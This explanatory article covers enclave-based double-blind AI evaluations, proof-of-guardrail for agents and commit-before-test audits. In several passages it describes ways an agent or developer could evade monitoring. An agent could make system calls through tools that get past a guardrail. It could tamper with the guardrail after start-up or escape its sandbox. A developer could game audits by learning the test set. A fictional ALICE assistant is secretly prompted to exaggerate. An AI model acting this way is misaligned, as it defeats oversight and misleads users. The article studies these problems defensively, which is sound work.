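Without an enclave, either the evaluator or the developer has to take a risk. An evaluator who tests a model over the internet sends every prompt to the developer in readable form and has to trust the developer's promise not to store it. Even an honest developer might accidentally train on the prompts, which would spoil the benchmark for later models. Alternatively, the developer can give the evaluator its weights. The partners' technical report, *Double Blind Evals*, notes that evaluators get direct access to weights for some high-stakes tests, but mostly when they have close ties to the developer. The partners knew of no outside evaluator who had received an unencrypted copy of a frontier model just to keep a benchmark secret.

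### How two parties agree on a computation

An enclave protects its contents from the machine's owner, but the evaluator and the developer also need protection from each other. In the PySyft protocol, they get it by approving each other's code:

1. **Launch.** One party starts the enclave and pays for it. This lets it switch the enclave off, but gives it no other privilege.
2. **Attest.** Each party asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software and checks the result.
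3. **Rehearse.** The parties can exchange mock versions of their secrets, such as a fake model that accepts and returns text in the right format. Each can then write code that will work with the real thing.
4. **Submit.** Each party uploads its code and its secret files.
5. **Approve.** Each party reviews the other's code, and nothing runs until both have agreed.
6. **Run.** The enclave runs the code and sends the results to whichever party the two have chosen, or to both.

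Step 5 is awkward when the code is a trade secret. A developer's inference code, which runs the model, may reveal the architecture, and an evaluator's code may reveal how the evaluator scores answers. A companion tool called syft-restrict lets each party black out the sensitive parts. It then checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an agreed list, such as a function that adds two arrays of numbers. If none of the listed functions can send data out of the enclave, or write it where other code will send it out, the hidden code can't either.

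This argument holds better for the evaluator's prompts than for the developer's weights. The evaluator is supposed to receive results, so hidden scoring code could copy some of the weights into them without opening a network connection. The list for the evaluator's code therefore also has to exclude functions that could expose the model. Limiting the size of the results would help too, because a page of scores is too small to hold a file of many gigabytes.

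### The 2024 trial with GPT-2

OpenMined first tried this approach in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a rehearsal that used the public model GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of the public biology dataset CAMEL-bio in place of the institute's confidential questions.

Each organisation kept its files on its own servers, and the evaluation ran in a Microsoft Azure enclave with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU. Both sides reviewed and signed the code and could read a shared log of every action in the project. When the run ended, the enclave sent the result to the researcher who had requested it, then shut down.

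The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the other 96% of the time writing, checking and approving the computation. They found the technical detail difficult and asked for something like the padlock icon browsers show for secure websites.

The trial left the model's architecture fully visible, which did not matter for GPT-2 but would matter for a commercial model. Trask and colleagues also warned that a larger model spread over many GPUs might leak information through the timing of messages between them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the trial gave useful feedback but missed the main goal of getting two organisations to trust enclaves with files they really wanted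 to keep secret.

### What happened in the Gemini pilot

In the 2026 pilot, both sides used material that was actually secret. AVERI's prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, an MLCommons benchmark that tests how models respond to dangerous requests. No model had processed these prompts before. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Their writers had signed strict confidentiality agreements, and most members of the MLCommons working groups had not seen the prompts. The Singapore institute's prompts were designed to elicit content that would be harmful specifically in Singapore.

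The enclave combined an Intel TDX virtual machine with one Nvidia H100. Google's software loaded the uncompressed weights into the enclave, and its model server communicated with PySyft through a channel that connects programs on the same machine. AVERI encrypted the prompts beforehand and decrypted the answers, and its staff judged them.

By OpenMined's account, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses. The second claim depends partly on code that handled the readable prompts and that nobody outside Google had read. This code went uninspected because using the list of approved functions would have required Google to rewrite Flash-Lite's inference code with components from open-source libraries, which the partners decided was too much work for the pilot. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it. The technical report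 doesn't mention whether the Singapore institute also accepted it.

The evaluators therefore had to rely on the rest of the enclave's software to block outgoing connections, and on Google not having written code that could bypass the block. Google had little to gain from stealing a few test prompts for a small model that was already on sale. The same arrangement would be riskier for a test that decided whether a company could release its next flagship model.

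The partners released no results. The technical report, Google's announcement and OpenMined's post do not give the number of prompts, a score or a sample answer. The technical report gives two version numbers for the AILuminate benchmark, 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another. It states that the framework adds less than 5% to the computation, but takes that figure from a 2023 Nvidia article and reports no measurement of its own.

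The pilot would not have produced an attested score in any case, because AVERI's staff judged the answers after decrypting them. Readers of any published score would have had to trust AVERI's judgement and its count. Human judgement may well be better than automatic scoring for subtle answers about weapons or self-harm, but an enclave can't attest to it. The enclave could still sign a digest of the answers so that a second evaluator could later check the same ones.

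### Which weights did the evaluators test?

*Double Blind Evals* does not mention a digest of the tested weights, either in the attestation or in any published record. The attestation covers the software the enclave loads, but the weights arrived separately at startup. If no other check identified them, the evaluators had to trust Google that the model in the enclave was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

They could have made a rough check without a digest by sending the same harmless questions to the enclave and to the public service and comparing the answers. Dittmar and colleagues used a similar method to look for a change in Apple's model. The technical report describes no such comparison.

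It also does not describe any way to tie the tested weights to the model Google serves to the public. In the protocol from Schnabl and colleagues, by contrast, the serving enclave loads weights only if their digest matches the one in the test record. To offer such a link, Google would have to serve Gemini from attested machines that report a digest of their weights to customers.

Even without attested public servers, a smaller change would have let AVERI and the Singapore institute confirm that they had tested the same weights. The program in the enclave could have hashed the weights as they arrived, together with a salt from Google, and included the resulting commitment in its attestation. Google would have had to use the same salt both times.

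Even if the weights matched, a different system prompt or safety filter could change how the model responded to requests for dangerous information. The technical report doesn't say whether the tested model had a system prompt or whether any of Google's usual filters were active.

The published details suggest an upper limit on the model's size. The machine had a single GPU with 80 GB of memory. If the whole uncompressed model was in that memory, it has fewer than 40 billion parameters at two bytes per weight, or fewer than 80 billion at one byte. The limit doesn't hold if part of the model stayed in the machine's ordinary memory. But developers often keep parameter counts secret, and a test on a larger model would reveal a similar limit unless the evaluators left the hardware out of their report.

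The partners also suggest that enclaves could help with tests of highly advanced models, because if a model tried to alter its weights or escape its sandbox, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would halt at once. But in the attestation they describe, the hardware measures software only as it loads. The technical report itself gives the example of an administrator who logs in and changes the code after the enclave has signed its hash. Stopping a model that tampered with its surroundings would require a separate program that kept checking them.

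### Google's part in the test

The technical report bases the security of enclaves on a separation of interests. A customer's data are safe, it argues, unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. In the pilot, the cloud provider and the developer were parts of the same company, and Google also had several other roles:

| Part of the test | Who was responsible |
|---|---|
| Weights and inference code | Google DeepMind and other Google teams |
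| Machine and data centre | Google Cloud |
| Operating system in the enclave | Google |
| Signing and checking the attestation report | Google's services |
| Processor and GPU | Intel and Nvidia |
| Software for submitting and approving code | OpenMined |
| Prompts | MLCommons and the Singapore institute |
| Judging the answers to the MLCommons prompts | AVERI |

The fourth row matters most. In the general design, each participant checks the hardware's signature for itself, but in the pilot the evaluators relied on a report, signed and verified by Google's services, that the enclave was genuine. The partners acknowledge that this increased the trust they had to place in Google.

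The evaluators also could not fully check the operating system. Google publishes the operating system's source code and expected measurements, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it. But each build uses private signing keys, so nobody else can rebuild it and get the same file. As with a secret artifact, the verifier had to take the reference value from the company under test.

The 2024 rehearsal separated the roles better. The model came from Anthropic, the machine belonged to Microsoft, and Microsoft and Nvidia ran the services that checked the attestations. Google could have come closer to this by letting AVERI rent the enclave from another cloud company, but it would then have had to send its weights to a competitor's data centre.

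The technical report does not identify who launched the enclave. Knowing would make little difference, because the launching party's only privilege is to switch the enclave off, which Google could do to any machine in its data centre.

The pilot therefore protects well against accidents. Google's ordinary logging systems could not have recorded the prompts, so a training team would have had no log of them to include in a dataset by mistake. The pilot protects much less well against Google deliberately reading the prompts, because Google wrote the hidden code, owned the machine and vouched for the enclave. Protection against accidents alone is still valuable, because accidental leaks are a serious concern for benchmarks.

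Most of what is publicly known about the pilot comes from the organisations that took part. Half of the technical report's 30 authors work at Google, including the first author, Andrew Trask, who also belongs to OpenMined. OpenMined lists Google among its early funders. These ties don't suggest that the account is wrong, but no independent group has yet publicly examined the set-up.

As in the GPT-2 trial two years earlier, the slowest steps were those done by people. The partners say legal agreements and code review, rather than computing time, are the main obstacle to more tests of this kind. Standard contracts and pre-approved evaluation code would let a new evaluator skip much of the negotiation. NIST is also working with OpenMined on secure evaluations using PySyft, and plans to use the findings to develop voluntary standards.

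### What auditors want to see

AVERI, which Miles Brundage co-founded after leaving OpenAI in October 2024, aims to do much more than run benchmarks. Brundage told Fortune (2026) that nobody forces AI companies to work with outside experts, so they "kind of write their own rules". The public has to take the companies' word for their safety test results. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its "systems and practices" against relevant standards.

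An enclave can help auditors examine the systems, but it can't show whether a company protects its weights from theft or whether managers listen when a safety team objects to a release. Auditors have to learn about those practices from documents and interviews.

Questions and answers may not be enough even for the model itself. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) argue in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that auditors can find many failures only by examining a model's internals. Developers sometimes give trusted groups, such as the UK institute or the non-profit METR, more access than ordinary customers get, but the amount varies. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign its safety chapter to give evaluation teams adequate access, which may include a model's internal calculations, and to take the security risks of that access into account.

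Developers fear that such access will leak the weights or the architecture. In a post for Tinfoil, McCann-Sayles and Verma add that even the size of the weights or of the serving code can be highly sensitive. Tinfoil's own Modelwrap format would reveal the size of the weights.

### Examining a model's internals inside an enclave

Pour Demain, an AI policy think tank in Brussels, has proposed a compromise in which the auditor can study a model's internals but can't take the weights away. The developer supplies the weights, the auditor supplies the tests, and both run inside an enclave that restricts and monitors what leaves it. The auditor could use several techniques:

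- **Activation capture** records the numbers that the model calculates between its input and its output, known as activations.
- **Representation steering** changes those numbers during a run to see how the answer changes.
- **Expert-routing analysis** applies to models that use only some of their components, called experts, for each token. It records which ones they use.
- **Input gradients** measure how strongly each part of the input affects the output.

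In June 2026, Pour Demain and Tinfoil reported a test with GLM-5.1, an open model of about 744 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. They used vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK institute that works with vLLM, a popular program for running language models. Nvidia's confidential mode slowed the runs by 33% to 38%, whereas it typically slows ordinary use of a model by 5% to 7%.

Most of the difference comes from the way the processor and the GPU communicate. The GPU performs hundreds of operations to produce one token, and the processor normally sends an instruction for each. vLLM saves time with a feature called CUDA Graphs, which records the whole sequence once and then replays it with a single instruction per token. But vllm-lens captures activations with hooks, small pieces of Python code that run as each layer runs. Replaying the recording skips the hooks, so vllm-lens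 has to turn CUDA Graphs off, and the processor goes back to sending instructions one at a time.

Confidential mode encrypts the traffic between processor and GPU but leaves the GPU's own calculations at full speed. The more often the two communicate, the more the encryption costs. McCann-Sayles and Verma separated the causes by timing three configurations, each with and without confidential mode:

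| Configuration | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode | Added by confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay on, no hooks | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Replay off, no hooks | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Replay off, with hooks | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

Turning off the replay alone raised the overhead from 11% to 33%, and the hooks added only a few points more. These timings seem to come from a different model or run, because the post separately lists GLM-5.1's overhead as 6.7% with the replay on and 33.4% with the hooks. The upper end of the 33% to 38% range therefore probably does not describe GLM-5.1.

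The percentages also leave out the larger slowdown, which comes from turning off the replay. Even without an enclave, this made the run 3.6 times as long. An auditor who uses the hooks in confidential mode waits 2.168 seconds, 4.9 times as long as the 0.445 seconds a customer waits when using the same model in the ordinary way. That is acceptable for an audit of a few thousand prompts. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect that a better version of the tool could recover some of the lost time by turning off the replay only for the layers under study.

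McCann-Sayles and Verma say one benefit of this approach is that the auditor knows it is testing the correct weights. This is true for GLM-5.1, since anyone can download the model and calculate the expected digest. With a secret model, the developer would have to supply the expected digest, and the auditor would face the same gap between tested and served weights as in the Gemini pilot.

The test also left the developer's main fear largely unexamined, because GLM-5.1's weights are public and nobody could steal them. An auditor who can export raw activations may be able to calculate the weights. Suppose that one step in a model multiplies 5,000 numbers by a table of weights W, so that

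y = Wx,

where x is the list of numbers that goes in and y is the list that comes out. Each token the model processes gives the auditor one x and one y. With 5,000 sufficiently different tokens, about as many as in ten pages of text, the auditor has enough equations to solve for every weight in the table, apart from rounding errors.

The enclave's export rules therefore matter as much as its encryption. An auditor might want to know whether a simple classifier can tell from the activations when a model is giving an answer it internally represents as false. The enclave could train and test the classifier on the full activations and release only its accuracy. But an auditor who wanted to investigate a surprising result would then have to ask for more data and negotiate over what could safely leave the enclave.

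## A public guardrail around a private agent

An outside test like the Gemini pilot takes a lot of negotiation because the evaluator needs access to the secret itself. A developer can instead keep its agent secret and unexamined, and prove only that public software checks what the agent does. Such software, usually called a guardrail, inspects an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls (requests to other software, for example to send an email) and blocks or changes any that break a rule.

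Xisen Jin and colleagues at the University of Southern California and Sahara AI, which develops technology for AI agents, proposed this approach in March 2026 under the name "proof-of-guardrail". Their paper, *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents, and What (Not) to Trust from It*, gives the example of an investment assistant from a fictional company, ALICE. ALICE advertises the assistant's answers as neutral and fact-checked, but it has switched off the fact-checker, and the secret system prompt tells the assistant to encourage people to buy ALICE's stock, exaggerating if necessary. When a user asks about the stock, the assistant says it could rise tenfold within a year.

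An audit program like Imamura's would check the prompt for the biased instruction. Proof-of-guardrail does not inspect the prompt, but lets the user verify that the fact-checker is running.

### How the proof works

The developer splits its software into a public part, which the hardware measures, and a private part, which it doesn't:

1. **Measure.** The developer starts an enclave with a public program called the wrapper, which contains the guardrail and its settings. The hardware measures the wrapper.
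2. **Load.** The developer sends the private agent, including its system prompt, to the running wrapper as secret input.
3. **Check.** When a user sends a message, the wrapper runs the agent and applies the guardrail to the message, the agent's tool calls and the answer.
4. **Sign.** The enclave obtains an attestation that contains the wrapper's measurement and H(x, y), a hash of the user's message x and the answer y.
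5. **Verify.** The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with the one she expects, and recomputes H(x, y).

Because the wrapper is public, users can calculate the expected measurement themselves. The measurement is the same for every agent behind that wrapper, because the hardware takes it before the agent is loaded.

Jin's *ClawGuard* describes a prototype for OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents. All traffic between the agent and its language model passes through the guardrail.

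In the ALICE example, the wrapper adds a public instruction to the private system prompt and runs the fact-checker on each answer. The instruction is to be factual and balanced and to refer people to a licensed adviser. It is the weaker constraint, because ALICE could use the private prompt to tell the model to ignore it. The fact-checker runs outside the model, so the private prompt can't switch it off. But it checks only for false statements, so the assistant could still mislead people by mentioning only ALICE's good quarters.

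### Speed and cost

The team tested OpenClaw agents that used OpenAI's GPT-5.1, on a rented server with Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They tried two guardrails. Meta's Llama Guard 3-8B model classified prompts from ToxicChat as safe or unsafe, and Loki, a fact-checking tool, checked answers to a set of factual questions.

| Step | In an enclave | Without an enclave | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard's check | 0.55 s | 0.42 s | 30% |
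| Answer to a ToxicChat prompt | 2.83 s | 2.05 s | 38% |
| Loki's check | 20.4 s | 16.0 s | 28% |
| Answer to a factual question | 2.41 s | 1.93 s | 25% |

Sahara AI attributes the delay to the extra step network traffic takes when entering and leaving the enclave. The percentages are rough because times varied widely between requests. Creating an attestation took about 100 milliseconds and verifying it took 5, so neither adds much to a fact-check that already takes 20 seconds.

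The server cost $0.192 an hour with an enclave and $0.0104 without one, or about $140 a month instead of $8. That is a large increase for a hobbyist but a small one for a company. As in the Cambridge audits, the cost is higher partly because a Nitro enclave needs a bigger machine.

The team also simulated three kinds of tampering, and verification failed every time. Changing the guardrail's code produced a wrong measurement, changing a byte of the attestation made the signature invalid, and changing the text of an answer produced a wrong hash. This confirms that the checks work as intended, although any change to hashed or signed data should fail this way. It is harder to establish whether the checks cover everything they need to.

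### What the user should check

The design specifies a hash of both the user's message and the answer, but the chat demonstration signs a hash of only the answer. Suppose the assistant tells one user "Yes, that's a sensible plan" when she asks about building up emergency savings. The operator could show the same answer, with its valid attestation, to someone who had asked about putting all his savings into ALICE's stock. Hashing the message along with the answer would prevent this.

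The user should also supply a nonce. AWS's *Nitro Enclaves Attestation Process* describes a field for one and recommends using each nonce only once. The attestation in Sahara AI's example has a timestamp but no nonce. A user could reject old timestamps, but the operator could still reuse a recent answer.

Sahara AI instructs users to compare a single measurement, PCR2. According to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, PCR2 covers the application but not the operating system's kernel or start-up files. A guardrail depends on the kernel to run it correctly, so users should also check PCR1, which covers those files, and PCR0, which covers the whole image.

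*A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), by the security auditing firm Trail of Bits, recommends checking all three for another reason. Nitro joins the parts of the image without marking the boundaries between them, so bytes could move from one part to the next without changing PCR0. The same ambiguity let the buyer open one commitment to two prices, although Trail of Bits considered it unexploitable in Nitro at the time.

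Trail of Bits also warns that users have to trust Amazon completely, because Amazon owns both the machines and the keys that sign the attestations. This arrangement helps users who distrust only the developer, because the host is neutral and the developer never has physical access to the machines.

### How often guardrails are wrong

An attestation that a guardrail ran is only as useful as the guardrail. In the team's test, the guardrail for unsafe content had an F1 score of 0.56. F1 combines two measures. Precision, P, is the share of flagged messages that really are unsafe, and recall, R, is the share of unsafe messages that the guardrail flags. The formula is

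F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

which gives 1 for a perfect guardrail and a low score if either measure is low.

Guardrails with different error rates could score 0.56. If precision and recall were equal, the guardrail would miss 44 of every 100 unsafe messages, and 44 of every 100 alarms would be false. If it never raised a false alarm, it would miss 61 of every 100 unsafe messages. If it caught 90 of every 100, about six in ten of its alarms would be false. The fact-checker also made mistakes.

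Guardrails are more reliable when a program can check the rule exactly. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a system that lets regulators monitor AI agents inside an enclave. Before an agent reads any outside text, a separate model plans the tool calls the agent should make. The system then compares the hash of each actual call with the hash of the planned one. In tests, it blocked every unplanned call and allowed every planned one.

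KNOX also uses a language model to judge whether sharing someone's data would break European or US privacy law. KNOX blocked 82% to 100% of the forbidden disclosures and allowed 90% to 96% of the permitted ones, depending on which model ran the agent.

The vendor in the opening example could use an exact rule to stop its sales agent from misstating delivery dates. The guardrail would compare each date in a message with the date in the vendor's order system and block the message if they differed. The customer would then know that the dates she receives match the order system, but she would still depend on the vendor to keep that system accurate.

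Sahara AI also warns that a dishonest developer could study a public guardrail and design an agent to get past it, and every attestation would still be valid.

### Confining the agent

The wrapper also has to stop the agent from bypassing the guardrail. Jin calls ClawGuard a research prototype and says its assurance depends on the agent being unable to run arbitrary commands inside the enclave. If the agent could run them, it might interfere with the guardrail after start-up without changing the measurement.

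The KNOX tests show how much can get around a guardrail that only watches tool calls. A tool that an agent has permission to use may itself make system calls, which are requests to the operating system to do things like open a file or connect to the network. In 100 test cases, the guardrail alone stopped 74% of the unauthorized actions. It stopped all of those that passed through it, but only 48% of those that came from inside a running tool. When Duddu and colleagues also had the operating system block every system call and file path the task didn't need, every unauthorized action was stopped. In these tests the attacker could only plant instructions in text that the agent read. A developer who writes the secret agent has much more freedom, so this result may not carry over.

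The restrictions should be in place, and in the attestation, before the secret arrives. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this for organisations that want to combine private code and data. The participants agree on a public list of rules for which components may exchange data and who receives each result. The enclave locks the list, so that nobody can change it without a full reset, and signs it. Each participant checks the signature before sending anything secret. The enclave then rejects any private code that requests access the list doesn't allow.

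These rules control where information can go but not its content. An investment assistant allowed to send its answer to the user could put anything in that answer. A guardrail can judge content, but only in the text that reaches it. A developer would therefore need both, with the sandbox ensuring that everything the agent sends passes through the guardrail.

Sahara AI suggests the simpler solution of letting the developer load only prompts and other text that can't run as a program. All the executable code would then be public and measured. This would suit a developer whose main secret is its prompt, but not one that wants to hide its agent's code.

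### Adding a commitment to the prompt

With proof-of-guardrail, the user learns a rule that applies whatever the prompt says, but she can't tell whether the prompt has changed. Suppose ALICE launches its assistant with a neutral prompt, waits for good reviews, and switches to the promotional prompt in June. The wrapper stays the same, so its measurement does too, and users see nothing unusual.

A salted commitment to the prompt, like the one in the purchasing example, would reveal that something changed in June, but it wouldn't by itself limit what the assistant could say. If ALICE had used the promotional prompt from the beginning, the commitment would never have changed.

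Combining the two takes only a small change to the wrapper. ALICE sends the salt along with the prompt, and the wrapper computes the commitment c as the buyer's server program did. For each answer, it then requests an attestation containing

user data = (c, H(x, y)) and nonce = n,

where n comes from the user. AWS allows 512 bytes of user data, and the two hashes need only 64.

The user can then use one attestation to confirm that the prompt hasn't changed since her last conversation and that the guardrail checked the answer. If the wrapper accepts only text from the developer, c can cover everything private that the developer loads. Otherwise, ALICE could change the agent's behaviour through its secret code without changing the prompt.

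*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) presents Omega, a system that also combines the two parts. Omega treats models, adapters and prompts as untrusted until it has measured them and added their digests to the agent's attested identity. A separate component, which the agent can't modify, applies a written policy to the agent's actions. Both the agent's provider and the user can supply a policy, whereas in proof-of-guardrail the developer chooses the guardrail. A prompt's digest in such an identity would need a salt to keep the prompt secret.

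### Models outside the enclave

The combined attestation would still not identify the model. In the team's tests, the agent called GPT-5.1 over the internet, so the model's weights were never in the enclave. If OpenAI changed the model behind that name, the wrapper's measurement and the commitment to the prompt would stay the same.

The team also used Llama Guard through an outside service, so the attestation showed that the wrapper requested a verdict and followed it, but not that the published Llama Guard weights produced that verdict. This is a more serious gap, because the guardrail is the part the proof is supposed to cover. The user has to trust the company that runs the service as well as Amazon.

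Running the guardrail model inside the enclave and reporting a digest of its weights would close this gap, because the user could compare that digest with one computed from the published weights. The developer would probably need an enclave with a GPU, since Llama Guard has 8 billion parameters and the Cambridge team found a model of that size very slow in a Nitro enclave without one. KNOX runs its models, including the one that judges privacy questions, on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU in confidential mode, and records a digest of the weights with each model's output. Its checks and records add less than 1% to the running time, not counting the slowdown from the enclave itself.

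## Committing before the test: when a certificate holds after the audit

A guardrail checks each answer as the agent gives it, but an audit of a model usually happens once, and customers then rely on the result for months. For example, an auditor picks a set of past claims, and the insurance company from the first section proves in zero knowledge that its private model decided at least 95% of them correctly. That proof covers only the past claims, but a policyholder who files a claim next month wants to know how often the model gets new claims like hers wrong.

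### Measured error and true error

Let h be the model and S the auditor's test set of n cases. Each case consists of the details x and the correct decision y. The measured error is the share of the test cases that the model gets wrong:

ℓ̂(h) = (number of cases in S with h(x) ≠ y) / n.

The true error is the chance that the model gets a new case wrong, where D is the source from which both the test cases and the later ones come:

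ℓ(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y], for a new case (x, y) drawn from D.

The test set is part of the public statement, so even a flawless proof from the insurer establishes the model's error only on the claims in that set. The commitment ensures that the same model decides next month's claims, but not that it decides them equally well. An enclave's signed score has the same limitation.

If the developer knows the test beforehand, the certificate can be badly misleading. Luck and colleagues show that a model can pass with over 99% accuracy on the audit data but be right on less than 30% of new cases from the same source.

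### Commit, sample, prove

Luck and colleagues' remedy is a protocol in three steps:

1. The developer commits to its model and sends the commitment c to the auditor.
2. The auditor draws n new cases at random from D and sends them to the developer.
3. The developer proves in zero knowledge that the committed model's measured error on these cases is within the limit.

Swapping the protocol's first two steps makes it insecure, even though the cryptography stays the same. In the safe order, the developer sees the test cases only after it can no longer change the model, so the cases are independent of both the model and its training data.

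The accompanying security definition requires the commitment to be binding and the audit to reveal nothing about the model except that it qualifies. It also requires that a developer whose model has a true error of at most t nearly always passes, and that any developer who passes, even a dishonest one, nearly always has a model whose true error is below a somewhat looser limit. The looser limit is needed because no finite test can reliably tell a true error of 5.0% from one of 5.1%.

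For accuracy, the auditor chooses a margin δ and passes the model if its measured error is at most t + δ. The guarantee is then a true error of at most t + 2δ. With a target of 5% and a margin of 2 points, the auditor accepts a measured error of up to 7%, with these results:

| True error of the model | Result of the audit |
|---|---|
| Up to 5% | Almost certain to pass |
| Between 5% and 9% | May pass or fail |
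| Over 9% | Almost certain to fail |

A customer who hears that the model passed an audit with a 5% target should therefore count on 9%.

The theorem behind the protocol covers any property that a random sample can test. Let p be the chance that a model beyond the looser limit passes on a fresh sample, and κ the chance of fooling the proof system. A dishonest developer without a good enough model then passes with probability at most about p + κ.

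The difficult part of the argument is handling a developer that might choose its model after seeing the cases. A hash commitment is binding only against limited computing power, so in principle c could have several openings for the developer to choose among. The argument is to run the extractor described earlier, which can recover the model from any successful prover, and then run it again with a new sample. If the extractor recovers two different models, the developer has found two openings of c, which binding rules out. If it recovers the same model both times, the developer had settled on that model before the second sample existed, and a model beyond the looser limit would pass that sample only with probability p.

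### Ten thousand fresh cases

Hoeffding's inequality gives a value for p. It limits how far the average of n independent results is likely to fall from its expected value. For a model fixed in advance,

Pr[ |ℓ̂(h) − ℓ(h)| ≥ δ ] ≤ 2·exp(−2nδ²).

With 10,000 cases and a margin of 2 percentage points, 2nδ² is 2 × 10,000 × 0.0004 = 8, so the chance that measured and true error differ by more than the margin is at most 2·exp(−8), or about 0.07%. This bound holds regardless of the model's size or how the developer trained it, even if the developer meant to deceive the auditor, provided the developer committed to the model before the test.

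Halving the margin takes four times as many cases:

| Margin | Fresh cases needed for the same 0.07% |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,600 |
| 2 points | 10,000 |
| 1 point | 40,000 |
| 0.5 points | 160,000 |

The Cambridge prototype used 500 prompts per benchmark. At the same confidence level, the inequality guarantees only that a score measured on 500 prompts is within about 9 points of the true one.

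Proving time also grows with the number of cases. South and colleagues needed 46 minutes to prove one token from nanoGPT. At that rate, a single machine would take more than ten months to prove 10,000 one-token answers. At FlashProve's rate of about nine seconds of GPU time per token, they would take about 25 hours.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound when errors are rare, so an auditor looking for rare failures can get a tighter one from an exact calculation. If a model gives no harmful reply to 10,000 fresh prompts, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.03%.

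Checking fairness takes more data. One common measure compares how often a model approves people from two groups. Luck and colleagues' bound for this measure is 4·exp(−2mδ²), where m is the number of cases from the smaller group and δ is the margin. The certificate guarantees a gap of at most t + 4δ, where t is the target. If the smaller group makes up a tenth of the claims, an auditor who wants 10,000 cases from it has to draw about 100,000. Even then, with a 2-point margin, the true gap could be up to 8 points above the target.

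These numbers hold only if the cases are independent. Ten thousand prompts made by changing the names in fifty templates give the auditor much less information than ten thousand independent ones.

### Nine published schemes

Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes for certifying accuracy, fairness or privacy and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six certify accuracy. Their designers don't say when the developer sees the test data, but they suggest public datasets, which any developer could study beforehand. In the other three, the developer supplies the data on which the certificate is based.

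Luck and colleagues stress that the cryptography in these schemes isn't broken. An auditor can repair the three accuracy schemes by using their proof systems unchanged in step 3. The only privacy scheme among the nine is harder to repair, because it certifies how the developer trained the model and so has no test set that an auditor could draw late.

A 2022 design by Kang and colleagues puts the steps in the right order. The developer first commits to its model and the customer to a test set, so neither party can adapt its choice to the other's. Both pay a deposit. The customer then reveals the test set, and the developer loses its deposit if it can't or won't prove the promised accuracy. The design has no formal guarantee about new data, but an analysis like the one above could perhaps add one.

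The other two resistant schemes can check the cases that customers submit. One issues each customer a fairness certificate for her own case. This needs no test set, but nobody gets any assurance before the service opens.

### Using the same test twice

Suppose the insurer fails the audit and retrains its model. If the auditor reuses the same 10,000 claims, the 0.07% bound no longer applies. For any fixed model, a small fraction of the possible test sets would give a misleading score. A developer that knows the test set can look for a model on which that set gives a misleading score.

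The problem arises even if the developer sees only the model's score. Hardt (2015) explains in *The reusable holdout* that when a team changes its model in response to its score on hidden data, the model comes to depend on those data, and the score can keep rising while the model's true performance stays the same.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, calculate how much protection remains. If the developer has received k bits of information about the test set, there are at most 2^k messages it could have seen, and it might respond to each with a different model. Each of these models has at most a 0.07% chance of a misleading score, so the overall chance is at most 2^k times as high. For 10,000 hidden cases, the bound on the next audit would be:

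| What the developer learned from the last audit | Possible messages | Chance of a misleading score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | At most 0.07% |
| Pass or fail | 2 | At most 0.13% |
| Score to the nearest whole per cent | 101 | At most 6.8% |
| Exact number of errors | 10,001 | No guarantee |

A single exact score is thus enough to void the guarantee, though the next score may still be correct. A larger test set, of about 22,500 cases, would restore the 0.07% after one earlier exact score.

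A hidden test set becomes unreliable much more slowly when the insurer learns only whether each model passed or failed. If the insurer keeps trying until it passes, every earlier result was "fail", so it could have planned the whole series of models in advance. The chance that any model in the series passes wrongly then grows only in proportion to the number of attempts, and is still below 7% after 100 attempts.

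All this assumes that the cases stay hidden from the developer. In the protocol above, the auditor sends the developer the cases in step 2, so the auditor can use each set only once. An enclave that keeps the cases from the developer, as in the Cambridge design and the Gemini pilot, makes reuse safer.

Dwork and colleagues also designed a program called Thresholdout that gets more use out of a hidden test set. In an audit, the developer would submit a model with an estimate of its score, and the program would compare the estimate with the hidden score. If the two are close, the program returns only the estimate, so the developer learns almost nothing about the hidden cases. If they aren't, the program returns the hidden score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed number of allowed corrections. It also varies the cut-off for "close" at random. The program can confirm an enormous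 number of good estimates, but the number of bad ones it can correct grows only with roughly the square of the number of hidden cases.

In practice, reuse often does less harm than the worst case allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined over a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle, where competitors could test themselves repeatedly on the same hidden data. It compared the public rankings on that data with final rankings on data used only once, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. This is reassuring about honest developers who see only their scores. It is less reassuring about dishonest developers, who need only the certificate, because the Kaggle competitors also wanted to do well on the final data.

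### What counts as fresh

Exposure to the questions themselves has a clearer effect. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, meaning models not yet trained further to act as assistants. One of them, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, reproduced 96% of the problems in the programming test HumanEval and their reference solutions without having them in its input. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked questions, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first place to last. The lower figure probably understates its ability, since it could presumably have solved some of the leaked questions anyway.

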